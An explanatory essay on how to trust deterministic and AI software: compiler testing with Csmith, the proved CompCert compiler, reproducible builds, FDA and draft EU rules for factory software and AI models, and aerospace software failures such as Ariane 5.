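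Even when people trust a tool, someone still has to do the checking. For a compiler without a proof of correctness, most of the evidence that it works comes from people who ran it on many programs and checked the results. They do this once for each version, and everyone who uses that version benefits.

### How often ordinary compilers are wrong

The best-known study of compiler errors is *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011). The researchers wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a single number calculated from the final values of its global variables. If the versions built by two compilers print 4172 and the version built by a third prints 9035, the third compiler is probably wrong.

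This solves the oracle problem, because nobody has to work out what a random program of several thousand lines should print. The method needs only a clear specification and several deterministic compilers that implement it, because any disagreement means that at least one of them is wrong. A tester can also compare the results from a single compiler with optimisation on and off.

The difficult part was generating programs with only one correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as letting certain integers grow too large, after which a compiler may do anything, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose between several options. A program that contained either could produce different checksums under different compilers even if every compiler were correct. Csmith therefore analyses each piece of code as it generates it, discards unsafe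 pieces and adds safety checks that run with the program.

Over three years, the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong machine code for others. Some of these compilers were regularly used for safety-critical equipment. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which blocks a new release until someone fixes the bug.

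A version of GCC that came with the Ubuntu operating system miscompiled a function that checked whether 1 was greater than 255, so the function returned true. This happened at every optimisation level, so turning the optimiser off, which programmers often do to avoid compiler bugs, would not have helped.

In another error, LLVM's optimiser took a test of whether a number was equal to 0 or less than −3 and kept only the second condition, which gives the wrong answer for 0. This simplification is valid for some pairs of numbers, such as 0 and 5, because 0 is already less than 5. LLVM checked whether the pair was suitable, but it treated −3 as an unsigned number, which turned it into a very large positive number.

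Compiling that program again would repeat the mistake, and the compiled program would mishandle 0 every time it ran. A second compiler without the faulty step would produce a program that gives a different answer.

Comparing compilers' outputs won't reveal a mistake that all the compilers make. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which programs written by separate teams shared many errors. But Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for a Csmith program. They suggest this is because most compiler bugs affect a program's internal representation, which varies greatly between compilers. The result is encouraging, though they couldn't have noticed an error that every compiler shared.

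When compilers produce different results for a random program, someone has to cut the program down to a few lines that a compiler clearly gets wrong, because compiler developers ignore reports based on huge random programs. But this happens with only a tiny fraction of the programs, and people don't read the rest. Yang and colleagues estimated that each bug cost less than $1,000 to find, including salaries and machines.

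### What the numbers mean for ordinary programs

The team also ran a million random programs through many versions of GCC and LLVM. GCC 4.5.0 produced wrong code for 0.0054 per cent of them, or about 1 in 18,500. LLVM's rate of wrong code ranged from 7.5 per cent in version 2.4 to 0.0002 per cent, or 1 in 500,000, in version 2.8.

Ordinary programmers should not expect these error rates. Csmith deliberately combines language features in unusual ways, so its programs have a different operational profile from a payroll program or a web browser. In testing with Csmith, programs averaging 81 kilobytes exposed the most bugs, because large programs combine many features. LLVM's developers had also been fixing bugs that Csmith found, which partly explains the later version's good result on Csmith's programs.

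Some of the bugs affect ordinary users. On at least eight occasions, somebody else independently reported a wrong-code bug that the team had already found. The danger is probably greatest for people who use unusual settings or compile unusual code, which code generators can also produce. Mainstream programs resemble code that millions of other users have already compiled. A study of aerospace software incidents found none caused by a compiler, which suggests that compiler errors are a small part of the overall risk.

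Random testing still finds bugs in compilers. *FeatureFuzz* (2026) describes a 72-hour test of GCC and LLVM that led to 122 bug reports, 106 of which developers confirmed. *Bug Histories as Sources of Compiler Fuzzing Mutators* (2025) reports 65 bugs in the same two compilers, found with test programs based on old bug reports. Of these, 42 were confirmed. *Bootstrapping Fuzzers for Compilers of Low-Resource Language Dialects Using Language Models* (2025) reports 88 bugs in newer compilers built with MLIR, a toolkit that many machine-learning compilers use. Developers had confirmed 40 of them when the paper appeared.

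Most of these recent bugs made the compiler crash or fail one of its own internal checks. Programmers notice a crash without reading any machine code, so silent errors matter more to someone deciding whether to trust unread output. *Finding and Understanding Miscompilation Bugs in the Solidity Compiler* (2026) focuses on silent errors in the compiler for Solidity, a language used to write blockchain programs. The paper's testing tool, SolSmith, found 25 bugs that produced wrong code. Eight had reached production versions and received a severity rating. SolSmith caught the other 17 before they could affect users, so regular testing can prevent many silent errors from reaching anyone.

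These totals cannot show whether compilers have become more or less reliable since 2011, because a longer search or a better testing tool would find more bugs in the same compiler.

### A compiler with a proof

CompCert, the compiler that Framatome uses, comes with a proof that the assembly code it produces, a readable form of machine code, has the same observable behaviour as the C source code. The proof covers every program that CompCert compiles successfully, provided the program has no undefined behaviour. A program called Coq, recently renamed Rocq, checks every step of the proof.

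Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert with Csmith. They found six errors that silently produced wrong code, all in a part of the front end that the proof did not yet cover. They also found crashes, and a mistake in the description of one processor that led CompCert to produce impossible instructions, which a later tool rejected. But they found none of the optimiser errors that were common in every other compiler they tested. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which they could not find wrong-code errors with Csmith.

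CompCert's remaining bugs are in its trusted computing base, the parts that the proof does not cover but that must be correct for its guarantee to hold. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines these parts closely. They include the software that turns CompCert's proved code into a working program, some of the early processing of C, the formal descriptions of C and of each processor, and Coq itself. After CompCert finishes, an ordinary assembler and linker must still turn its output into a complete program.

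The bugs that Monniaux and Boulmé discuss were all outside the proved parts, mostly in the last stage, which expands some complex operations and writes out the assembly code. This stage once wrote the arguments of a rarely used multiplication instruction in the wrong order. An error in the code for copying blocks of memory silently produced wrong programs on four types of processor. These are ordinary programming mistakes, and Monniaux and Boulmé recommend the usual remedies, such as systematically testing every case.

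Another bug, in an experimental version of CompCert, came from an inaccurate description of a processor. The description assumed that a special instruction always returned zero when it read from a location the program wasn't supposed to use, but the real processor sometimes returned whatever was stored there. The proof still succeeded because it was about the processor as described.

Berard and Kreckel replaced most of CompCert's unproved code for copying memory with a proved version. The change also made one part of their reactor software run 1.64 times as fast on average. A small unproved step remains, and Framatome has not yet added the change to its production tools.

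CompCert therefore deserves more trust than an ordinary compiler, although both are equally repeatable. But if the source code contains a mistake, such as a wrong pension deduction, the machine code CompCert produces will contain it too.

### Reproducible builds

Repeatability also helps show where a program came from. Someone who downloads a program usually receives only its machine code, or binary. Even if the developer publishes the source code, the user can't easily tell whether the binary came from it. An attacker might have added something during compilation. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, attackers changed the source code while the company's system was compiling it. The company then signed the result and sent it to thousands of customers, whose computers accepted the signature.

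A build is reproducible if anyone using the same source code, tools and instructions can produce the same binary, bit for bit. Outsiders can then compile the published source code themselves and compare their binary's hash, a short fingerprint, with that of the developer's binary, so nobody needs to read the machine code. If several independent people get the same hash as the developer, an attacker would have had to tamper with all their computers in the same way to alter the binary unnoticed.

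Many builds aren't reproducible by default. The tools may record the time or the folder name, or process files in whatever order the disk supplies them. Two binaries can differ in thousands of places yet behave identically, so someone comparing them can't tell these harmless differences from an attack. Developers who want reproducible builds have to remove every such source of variation.

A matching fingerprint shows that the binary came from that source code and those tools, but not that either is correct. If everyone uses the version of LLVM that mishandles 0, everyone gets the same faulty binary. The same applies to a malicious compiler. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that secretly added a back door to the login program. It also added the code that did this to any new copy of itself, so inspecting the compiler's source code would reveal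 nothing.

A second compiler can also expose this trick. Suppose a tester suspects compiler A and has its source code and an unrelated compiler, B. She compiles A's source code with B, then uses the resulting copy of A to compile the same source code again. If the builds are reproducible and A has no back door, the result should match the binary that A produces when it compiles its own source code. A mismatch would show that something in A's binary did not come from its source code, but the test could miss a back door that B also contained.

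Customers of closed software can't run any of these comparisons, because they don't have the source code. The vendor could let an outside auditor rebuild the program under a confidentiality agreement and publish its fingerprint. Customers could then check that their copy matches the source code the auditor saw, but they would still need other evidence that it calculates the right answers.

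## Factory software for medicines and medical devices

A company that makes insulin pumps may run its factory on closed software. The company can't rebuild the program or prove anything about it, but it is still responsible if the software fails to catch a faulty pump. It has to show in some other way that the software works as intended.

The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software*, revised in February 2026, advises makers of medical devices on the software they use in production and quality management, such as programs that control an oven's temperature or track complaints. It doesn't cover the software inside the devices. The advice isn't binding, and a company may use another method that satisfies the law. European regulators have drafted rules that would allow AI in the most important tasks in medicine factories only if its output is deterministic,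 a condition the FDA doesn't set.

### When nobody verifies the output

Since 2 February 2026, US regulations on device manufacturing have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. Clause 7.5.6 requires manufacturers to validate any production process if they cannot or do not verify its output afterwards and would therefore discover defects only once the product was in use. Sterilisation is one example. Manufacturers can test whether a packaged syringe is sterile only by opening it, which makes it unusable. They therefore show in advance that the process reliably kills microbes, and then keep the process the same.

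The aviation rule for tools also applies only when nobody verifies the output. But ISO 13485 requires manufacturers to validate production software before using it, even if someone inspects every finished product. The standard requires the effort to be in proportion to the risk, and the FDA lets manufacturers do less work on the software if they verify everything the process produces.

### Intended use, risk and tests

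The manufacturer first writes down what it will use each part of the software for. The FDA gives the example of an ordinary spreadsheet in a factory that cures parts. If workers only type in times and temperatures, the manufacturer may only need to assess the vendor and install the spreadsheet properly. If the manufacturer adds a formula that calculates statistics from those readings to monitor the curing, it may have to validate the formula as well. Email and accounting software are generally exempt because they aren't specific to production, so even a pacemaker factory could use the faulty payroll program without breaking this rule.

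The manufacturer then works out how each feature could fail and what would follow. It should consider any failure it can reasonably foresee, such as a power cut, even if the failure is unlikely. The FDA calls a feature a high process risk if its failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety.

Two of the FDA's examples involve nearly the same software, which orders materials and delivers them to the production line. In one factory, a qualified person checks the materials before use and should catch a mix-up, so the manufacturer rates the risk as intermediate. In the other, the software also does the checking, so the manufacturer rates the risk as high. As with the compiler on the two braking projects, the evidence needed depends on whether anything else would catch a mistake.

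The choice of test depends on the risk. In a scripted test, the tester follows written steps and compares the results with the expected ones listed in the script. For the restocking software, she might scan a batch of expired plastic and check that the software rejects it. In an unscripted test, she has a goal but no set steps. She might try to make the software fail in ways that similar programs have failed before, or explore it and follow up anything odd. The FDA suggests scripts mainly for high-risk features, but accepts that unscripted testing sometimes suits those features better, perhaps because a script covers only the problems its writer thought of.

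In two of the guidance's examples, the FDA also has the manufacturer test high-risk functions for repeatability in various scenarios. This is the closest the guidance comes to a test of determinism. Repeating a test may expose an elusive bug, but not a fault like the one in the payroll program.

Since the manufacturer can't read the code, much of its other evidence comes from the vendor. The manufacturer can ask how the vendor develops and tests software, look at security documents and certificates, and perhaps visit. The FDA accepts that vendors may share little and that a visit may not be feasible, in which case the manufacturer can combine whatever other information it has. For some low-risk features, the vendor's own work may be all the assurance the manufacturer needs. This evidence is indirect, and a vendor with good practices and a current certificate can still release a faulty version.

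Finally, the manufacturer records the intended use, the risk, the tests, any problems and the conclusion, with the tester's name and the date. In the FDA's example record, Jane Smith tests a spreadsheet that graphs defects. She types text into a field meant for numbers, and the row shows an error. The manufacturer restricts the field to numbers, and the spreadsheet passes when she retests it. If something goes wrong later, investigators can see what she tested and on which version.

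### A cloud system worked through

One of the FDA's longer examples is a system for managing the development of new products. The vendor runs it on its own computers, and the manufacturer's staff use it over the internet. The system has many functions, but this manufacturer wants it only for project management, which includes collecting requirements, drawing up plans, tracking progress and storing signed records. The manufacturer needs no custom features and sets up only basics such as accounts and user roles.

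The manufacturer assesses the vendor's development methods, quality system, certificates, security and reliability. It also signs a service agreement on matters such as data integrity, availability and how the vendor will handle changes. It then considers three groups of functions separately.

| Functions | What a failure could do | What the manufacturer tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting and planning projects | Damage the quality record | Checks the settings, then has users explore the functions without a script |
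| Electronic signatures | Break or delay compliance with rules on signatures | Has users work through realistic scenarios |
| Access control and change history | Undermine the integrity of the records | Checks the settings, writes an automated test of access rights and has users explore the reports |

None of these failures would foreseeably compromise a patient's safety, so the manufacturer rates none of the functions as a high process risk. If the manufacturer later used the same system to decide which products to release, it would have to repeat the analysis and would probably reach a different answer.

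The automated test is there because the vendor updates the system automatically. The vendor sends the manufacturer a summary of each change to the functions named in their agreement, along with its test results. The manufacturer decides whether the change could affect its own use of the system, runs tests in proportion to the possible effect and records what it did. A script that checks access rights in a few minutes makes it practical to test every time.

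This arrangement depends on the vendor describing its changes accurately. A programmer who alters shared code may not realise that the change affects signatures, and the vendor's summary will then omit the change that matters most. The manufacturer's tests give some protection, but only for the functions they cover. The FDA chose a fairly low-risk example here, and doesn't include one of an automatic update to cloud software that could endanger patients.

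### How an update ends the validated state

The FDA considers software to be in a validated state when it is fit for its intended use and the manufacturer keeps it under control throughout its life. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, describes the validated state as a claim about continuity, meaning that earlier test results are still useful only if the current system is sufficiently similar to the one that passed. (GMP stands for good manufacturing practice, the rules for making medicines.)

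After an update, earlier test results may no longer apply. For example, the vendor of the cloud system might rewrite the code that checks permissions, and the new version might let any team member edit a signed record. The manufacturer's tests correctly showed that nobody could do this in the old version, but they don't establish the same for the new one, even though the software is deterministic.

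Not every update requires the manufacturer to validate the software from scratch again. If the vendor has only changed the colour of a menu, a short written assessment may be enough. But somebody has to find out what has changed before deciding that it doesn't matter. A company that installs software on its own machines can usually postpone an update until it has done this. A cloud vendor may update all its customers overnight, so the manufacturer needs a contract that requires the vendor to report changes.

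Drapeau thinks the problem is worse with AI models that a vendor hosts. The vendor can replace the model, rewrite the standing instructions it receives with every question, or adjust its safety filters. Customers may not be able to see these changes, so they may not know when to reassess the model.

For certain devices that the FDA has approved individually, a manufacturer must also give the agency 30 days' notice of a change to its production methods that affects safety or effectiveness. Changing software that automatically adjusts a critical temperature could require this notice. A change to software that only tracks the progress of work would generally go in the annual report instead.

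### Europe's draft rules for AI

The European Commission and PIC/S published the draft Annex 22 for consultation in July 2025. It would add to the EU's existing rules on computerised systems in medicine factories, and companies elsewhere that export medicines to the EU would also have to follow it. The draft's main rules apply to AI in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

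A vaccine factory might use a machine-learning model to accept or reject each filled glass vial from a photograph. This use is critical because a cracked vial may let in bacteria. The draft would allow only a static, deterministic model for this job, which rules out chatbots. The factory could still use a chatbot to write a staff notice about parking if a qualified person took responsibility for the result.

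Before the vial model is tested, an expert in the process must set the standard it has to meet, which must be at least as high as that of the process it replaces. This rule is sensible, but many companies would find it hard to follow. If people currently inspect the vials, the company has to know how many cracks they miss, and Drapeau says most organisations have never measured their staff's error rates.

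Suppose the company does measure its inspectors and finds that they miss 1 cracked vial in 100. PIC/S asks for enough test data to give "adequate statistical confidence", without setting a figure. If the company chooses 99 per cent, then by the calculation used for the reactor, the model would have to catch 459 cracked vials in a row to show that it does no worse than the inspectors. If only 1 vial in 10,000 is cracked, finding that many in ordinary production would mean going through about 4.6 million vials. In practice, the company would save cracked vials over a long period or make some with realistic cracks.

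The test must also include enough examples from every relevant subgroup. The vial company might need separate sets for cracks, loose stoppers and specks of dirt, and perhaps for each factory. Otherwise, excellent results on common cracks could raise the average enough to hide the model's failure to detect rare specks. The company should also count the sound vials that the model rejects, as with unnecessary reactor shutdowns.

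PIC/S wants companies to label each test vial with the right answer very accurately, for example by having several experts judge the vial independently or having a laboratory check it for leaks. It advises against using generative AI to create test images or labels unless the company can fully justify doing so.

The strictest rules keep the test data away from the people who train the model. A model can memorise its training examples and do badly on new ones, so testing it on the training examples would overstate its ability. The company must restrict access to the test data, log who looks at it and record every use. An employee who has seen the test vials shouldn't help to train the model. If the company is too small to arrange this, that employee may help only alongside a colleague who hasn't seen them.

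A model can score well for the wrong reason. If most of the cracked vials in the training photographs came from one tray, the model might have learned to recognise the tray rather than the cracks. PIC/S therefore asks companies to record which features of an image influenced each decision, for example with a heat map laid over the photograph, and to review these features before approving the test results.

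### Confidence thresholds and monitoring

Many models give a confidence score with each answer. PIC/S asks companies to log these scores during testing and to set a threshold so that the model classifies a vial only when its answer is likely to be reliable. It also asks them to consider having the model mark a vial as undecided when the score is very low.

This can reduce human checking to a small part of the output. If the vial model were undecided about 2 per cent of vials, an inspector would look at only 200 of every 10,000. The method works only if wrong answers tend to get low scores. A company can check this on its test data, but the model may still give a high score to a wrong answer about a kind of vial it has never seen, and nobody would review that mistake.

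After the model goes into use, the company must control any changes to the model, the equipment around it and the process it is part of, including the objects it examines. If a new supplier's glass is slightly greener, for example, the company must decide whether to retest the model, and justify the decision if it doesn't. It must also be able to detect unauthorised changes.

Monitoring is meant to detect changes that nobody decided to make. For example, a lamp above the production line may fade over several months, so that the model receives darker photographs. The model is still deterministic and would give the same answers if it received the earlier photographs again, but its input has changed. Measuring the brightness of the photographs, as part of the input monitoring that PIC/S proposes, would reveal the fading. To measure the model's performance, someone has to know the right answers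 for at least some vials, so the company might send a few with known cracks down the line every morning.

### Testing less and reviewing more

If a company tests a model less because the model only advises a person, the company must include that person's responsibilities in the description of the model's use and keep records of the reviews. It must also monitor the reviewers' training and consistency, as it would for any manual job. Under clause 10.5, whether people must review or test every output depends on how critical the process is and how well the company has tested the model.

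In Pharmaceutical Online, the consultant Sachin Bhandari calls this a trade, in which a documented human check makes up for missing tests. In his experience, companies find the human check harder because they have more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews things consistently.

The human check failed at one of Bhandari's clients. The company had built an AI tool that read reports of factory incidents and proposed a risk rating for each. The quality team approved every rating, and each seemed reasonable. Months later, a periodic review compared the ratings by site and found that one site had never received a rating above medium, although some of its incidents deserved one. The developers had trained the tool on reports from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When the tool didn't find words such as "sterile", it rated the incident low or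 medium.

In this case, people checked every output and still missed the error, which was found only when many results were compared afterwards. Making the tool more repeatable wouldn't have helped, because it was already consistently wrong about the packaging site. A good test with a separate subgroup for each site probably would have helped. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site that wasn't in its training data. Using the tool at a new site can invalidate the earlier evidence even if the software hasn't changed.

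This was only one company, and Bhandari doesn't say how carefully its staff read the reports. But even if the reviewers had read more carefully, they might not have overcome the disadvantage of seeing one plausible rating at a time.

Drapeau also wants companies to test the reviewers, for example by planting a fabricated reference or an altered fact in a document and seeing whether a reviewer finds it under realistic time pressure. He would approve a reviewer only for a particular system, version and task, and reassess that approval after any significant update. Companies could then measure how well reviewers catch errors, though frequent updates would be expensive.

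### Whether determinism should decide

The FDA added AI and machine-learning tools to the software its method covers when it first finalised the guidance, according to *FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance* (Craven, 2025). A device maker would therefore follow the same steps for an AI tool as for a spreadsheet, whether or not the tool always gives the same output for the same input. If the tool rejected faulty pumps with little or no human review, it would generally be a high process risk, and the manufacturer would need strong evidence that it worked.

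The FDA does not specify how to collect that evidence for a machine-learning model. For example, its guidance has no equivalent of the European rules on separating test data from training data. It also lets manufacturers rate their own risks, and they have a financial reason to rate them low. An inspector who disagrees has to dispute each rating separately.

The European test is easier to apply because an inspector can give the vial model the same photograph twice and compare the answers. If a cracked vial reached a hospital, determinism would also help investigators reproduce the mistake, as it did with the wrong payslip.

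But the draft combines two conditions, frozen parameters and identical answers, that deserve different weight. Freezing the parameters is important to any argument from testing, because a model that keeps learning is no longer the program that was tested. Requiring identical answers is harder to justify on safety grounds, because engineers can measure a frozen model's error rate even if its answers vary, as with the rival payroll program. Such a model might be safer than a deterministic one that misses the same kind of crack every time.

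Medicine makers already validate processes that vary. Drapeau mentions that potency tests using living cells never give exactly the same result twice. Companies set acceptable limits and watch for results outside them. They also rely on people for critical tasks, which nobody has proposed banning, even though a person may judge the same case differently on different days.

Drapeau has stronger reasons for caution about large language models. A company that buys one can't show that its test documents were absent from the training data. The model may write a convincing explanation that doesn't describe how it reached its answer. It can assign a high probability to a false sentence, which makes a confidence threshold unreliable. The vendor can also change the model. These problems don't come from randomness, so they would all remain even if a vendor met that part of the draft's wording by making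 the model always give the same answer to the same input.

The American approach hasn't freed manufacturers from human review either. Drapeau reports that in April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to a medicine manufacturer that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit. The regulation the FDA cited also requires the unit to approve specifications written by employees.

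### The consultation and the workshop

The European draft, which inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote with PIC/S, attracted about 1,300 comments (EMA, 2026). ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, argued in its response that limiting critical uses to static models would restrict innovation. It wanted companies to be allowed to use models that keep learning, models with variable outputs and generative AI if they evaluated these rigorously and justified them according to the risk.

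Many others made a similar objection. GMP Publishing reports that Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA's inspectors' group, said in a 2026 conference talk that one of the main themes of the consultation was that the rules shouldn't ban particular technologies outright. Many respondents preferred to consider how critical the task was, what the company would use the model for, and what controls and oversight it had, which is close to the FDA's method. Most of the people making this argument want to use or sell the technology. They may still be right, but the number of comments is a poor measure of the argument's strength.

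The EMA responded by asking for evidence and held a workshop on 30 June 2026, followed by a closed session of the drafting group on 1 July. The EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* page for the event lists the questions it put to experts, many of them about guardrails, meaning controls that prevent, detect or contain a model's errors. The EMA asked how reliably guardrails could stop a model from inventing data, what evidence would show that they worked, and how they could stay effective after the model changed. It also asked whether human oversight was enough to ensure accuracy, and whether there were critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

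The EMA had invited academics, other regulators and industry experts. But in its *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), the speakers leading all six topics came from three industry associations, including ISPE. Independent specialists could still have contributed, but manufacturers had the best opportunity to frame the discussions.

Drapeau takes the workshop as a sign that the EMA is seriously considering a way to allow generative AI in critical uses, though he says this is his own reading. The agency hasn't committed itself, and regulators said at a meeting with industry in February that they had no position yet on the companies' requests.

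The timetable has also slipped. In February, the EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) set a target of sending the text to the European Commission in the last quarter of the year. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting gave early 2027 as the publication date. On 4 November, Bhandari still described the annex as a draft.

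## Spacecraft and aircraft software that failed the same way every time

Flight software for rockets and aircraft is usually deterministic, and engineers usually test it more thoroughly than a factory tests a spreadsheet. When it fails, the loss is often serious enough that an official inquiry works out exactly what happened.

### Fifty-five incidents

Two NASA teams spent two years collecting cases in which software behaved unexpectedly and caused harm, delay or a close call. They searched mission archives, aviation reports, books and journals, and kept every credibly documented case that programmers might, in hindsight, have prevented by writing the software differently. In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop analyses the 55 incidents they kept, which date from 1962 to 2023. Spacecraft and launch vehicles account for 39, aircraft for 8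 and missiles for 2. The other 6 are well-known medical and commercial failures. People died in 7 of the incidents, and another 19 led to the loss of a vehicle or a whole mission.

Prokop notes that in every case the software arguably did exactly what its programmers had written. It produced wrong output in 47 incidents, or 85 per cent. In the other 8 it went silent, meaning that it crashed or fell far behind. Silence is easier to catch because a simple device called a watchdog timer can detect when a computer stops sending signals, but not when it sends wrong numbers on time.

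Prokop also recorded where each error began. The examples come from her earlier report on 47 of the incidents, *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (2023).

| Where the error began | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code or logic | 58% | A Soyuz capsule returning to Earth ran a program meant for docking |
| Configurable data | 16% | Someone entered the Earth's rotation for Gemini 5 as 360 degrees a day instead of 360.98 |
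| Sensor input | 15% | Mars Polar Lander's software mistook the jolt of its unfolding legs for touchdown |
| Commands from people | 11% | A command meant to improve Viking 1's battery charging overwrote the data that pointed its antenna |

In 22 incidents, or 40 per cent, Prokop judged that the program lacked code that would have prevented the failure. In 2007, for example, a squadron of F-22 fighters lost navigation and communication when it crossed the International Date Line. Testers who check a program only against its requirements would miss this fault unless the requirements covered the date line, and Prokop thinks requirements are rarely so detailed. She recommends tests that imitate a real flight on real hardware or use unusual or random inputs.

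She attributed 9 incidents to things the engineers could not reasonably have known in advance. A Delta III rocket, for example, developed an unexpected rolling motion in 1998, used up its hydraulic fluid and veered off course. Only 10 incidents involved ordinary programming mistakes, and none came from a compiler, a programming language or an operating system. Most of the problems came from software requirements that people had gotten wrong or left out.

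Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these incidents, because the teams didn't count the flights on which the software worked. They could include only failures that somebody had noticed and documented. A computer that crashes and restarts within seconds rarely delays a mission, so the list probably contains too few harmless crashes.

Prokop acknowledges that the categories are subjective too, and some of her judgements changed. Her slides, *Software Common Mode Failure Incidence* (Prokop, 2022), traced an outage at Amazon's cloud service to an operating system error, but the final study attributes no incident to operating systems. A few such changes would not eliminate the large difference in frequency between wrong output and silence, but the smaller percentages are rough.

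### Forty seconds of Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 made its first flight on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds into the launch sequence, it swerved, broke up and exploded. The official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to a program that had worked well on the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

The program ran in the rocket's inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's position and movements. The unit has to align itself before launch, which takes 45 minutes or more. On Ariane 4, the unit switched to flight mode a few seconds before lift-off, and engineers let the alignment software run for 50 seconds after the switch so that they could restart a countdown interrupted at the last moment without aligning the unit again. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the engineers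 kept it, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked.

During those seconds, the software calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed. It stored the value as a 64-bit number and then converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The programmers had found seven variables that might become too large for such a conversion. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, reasoning that these three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of the horizontal value on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast.

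The rocket carried two inertial units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. The value became too large in the standby unit 36.7 seconds after main engine ignition began. The conversion failed, and the unit shut itself down, as its specification required after any such error. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later.

As the active unit shut down, it sent diagnostic data, which the rocket's main computer read as flight data. The main computer then swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned so sharply that the air tore it apart, which triggered its self-destruct system. Prokop counts this failure as wrong output, although it began with two computers shutting down, so even her clearest distinction can be hard to apply.

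The shutdown rule made sense for the random component failures its designers had in mind, because one unit could shut down and the rocket could rely on the other. A unit that shut down could not restart in flight, because recalculating the rocket's orientation after a shutdown is too difficult.

The engineers had tested the inertial unit rigorously, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 required. But they never tested it with Ariane 5's flight path, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. In simulations of the full flight, they replaced the inertial units with software models. Lions concludes that a ground test using simulated signals from the planned flight would have exposed the fault.

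After the accident, investigators ran the software with Ariane 5's actual flight path, and it failed in the same way. Being able to reproduce the failure helped them finish the inquiry in about five weeks. One test with that flight path before launch would have revealed the bug, but no number of tests with Ariane 4's flight path would have. Ariane 4's successful flights were good evidence that the software worked on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 had a different operational profile.

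Lions reports that the board found the Ariane programme treating software as correct until someone showed it to be at fault. The board criticised this view and preferred to assume that software is faulty until the best accepted methods can show that it is correct.

### Identical copies fail together

Engineers call the Ariane 5 accident a common-cause failure, meaning that one cause made several supposedly separate units fail at once. Many spacecraft carry three or four identical computers that run the same program and vote on each output. Voting protects against hardware faults, because a component is unlikely to fail in two computers at the same moment, but it can't detect a reproducible software fault, because every computer produces the same wrong output.

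Suppose each of two flight computers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down during a flight. If the breakdowns are independent, both will break down on about 1 flight in a million. Now suppose they run the same software, and it has a fault that is triggered on 1 flight in 1,000. Both computers will then fail on about 1 flight in 1,000, and adding a third or fourth computer with the same software won't lower that rate.

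Identical computers running deterministic software can also disagree if they receive different inputs, even when the software is working as written. While ground crews were fuelling the Space Shuttle for a 2008 flight, a cracked diode outside the computers sent each of the four a different signal from the same sensor. Each computer got a different result, so there was no majority, and fuelling stopped.

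The usual safeguard against identical failures is a backup that runs different software. The aviation guidance DO-178C treats this as extra protection on top of normal verification, because developers usually can't measure how different two programs are. It also warns that a system that compares the programs may treat small differences between them as errors and shut down a function that was working.

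Prokop concludes from the missing code in her study that two teams working from the same incomplete requirements will probably leave out the same thing, even if they use different programming languages and processors. She therefore recommends that the backup's developers start from separate requirements and test their program separately.

### When trying again works

In 1988, two men were returning from the space station Mir in Soyuz TM-5 when the capsule's engine shut down too early to bring them home. They restarted it, and it shut down early again. Ground staff found that the computer was running a program from a docking with Mir several months earlier. They sent up new software, and the crew landed safely after an extra day in orbit.

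NASA postponed the first Space Shuttle launch in 1981 because of a different kind of fault. Twenty minutes before the scheduled lift-off, the backup computer could not synchronise with the main ones. Earlier changes to the program had created a 1 in 67 chance that the computers' clocks would start out of step. If that chance is the same at every start, a restart would succeed about 98.5 per cent of the time.

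A retry on Soyuz repeated all the conditions that caused the failure, but restarting the Shuttle's computers would probably have changed the one condition its failure depended on. Elusive bugs tend to be like the Shuttle's. Kacker and colleagues found that they usually need more factors to coincide than reproducible bugs do, so a second attempt is likely to change at least one of those factors.

The value of retrying therefore depends partly on how common each type of fault is. *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* (Weiss, Gautham and colleagues, 2021) reports Grottke and colleagues' classification of 520 faults in the on-board software of 18 NASA missions. Of these, 61.4 per cent were reproducible and 36.5 per cent were elusive, including 4.4 per cent whose effects built up as the software ran. Weiss and colleagues call the share of reproducible bugs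 surprisingly high. One might expect testing to remove most of them and leave mainly elusive ones.

Chillarege estimates that 20 to 40 per cent of one product's faults were elusive, which he considers very comparable to NASA's figure. The elusive share seemed to fall as that product aged, though he warns against generalising from one case. Both figures are shares of faults, so a fault that causes a failure every week counts the same as one that causes a failure once in ten years. Nobody can therefore conclude from them that a retry would cure about a third of failures.

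In Prokop's study, rebooting would have helped in only 4 of the 55 incidents. These were 3 of the 8 silent failures and 1 of the 47 cases of wrong output. The results for silent failures are less certain than those for wrong output, because there were few silent cases and the study probably didn't include crashes that a reboot quickly fixed.

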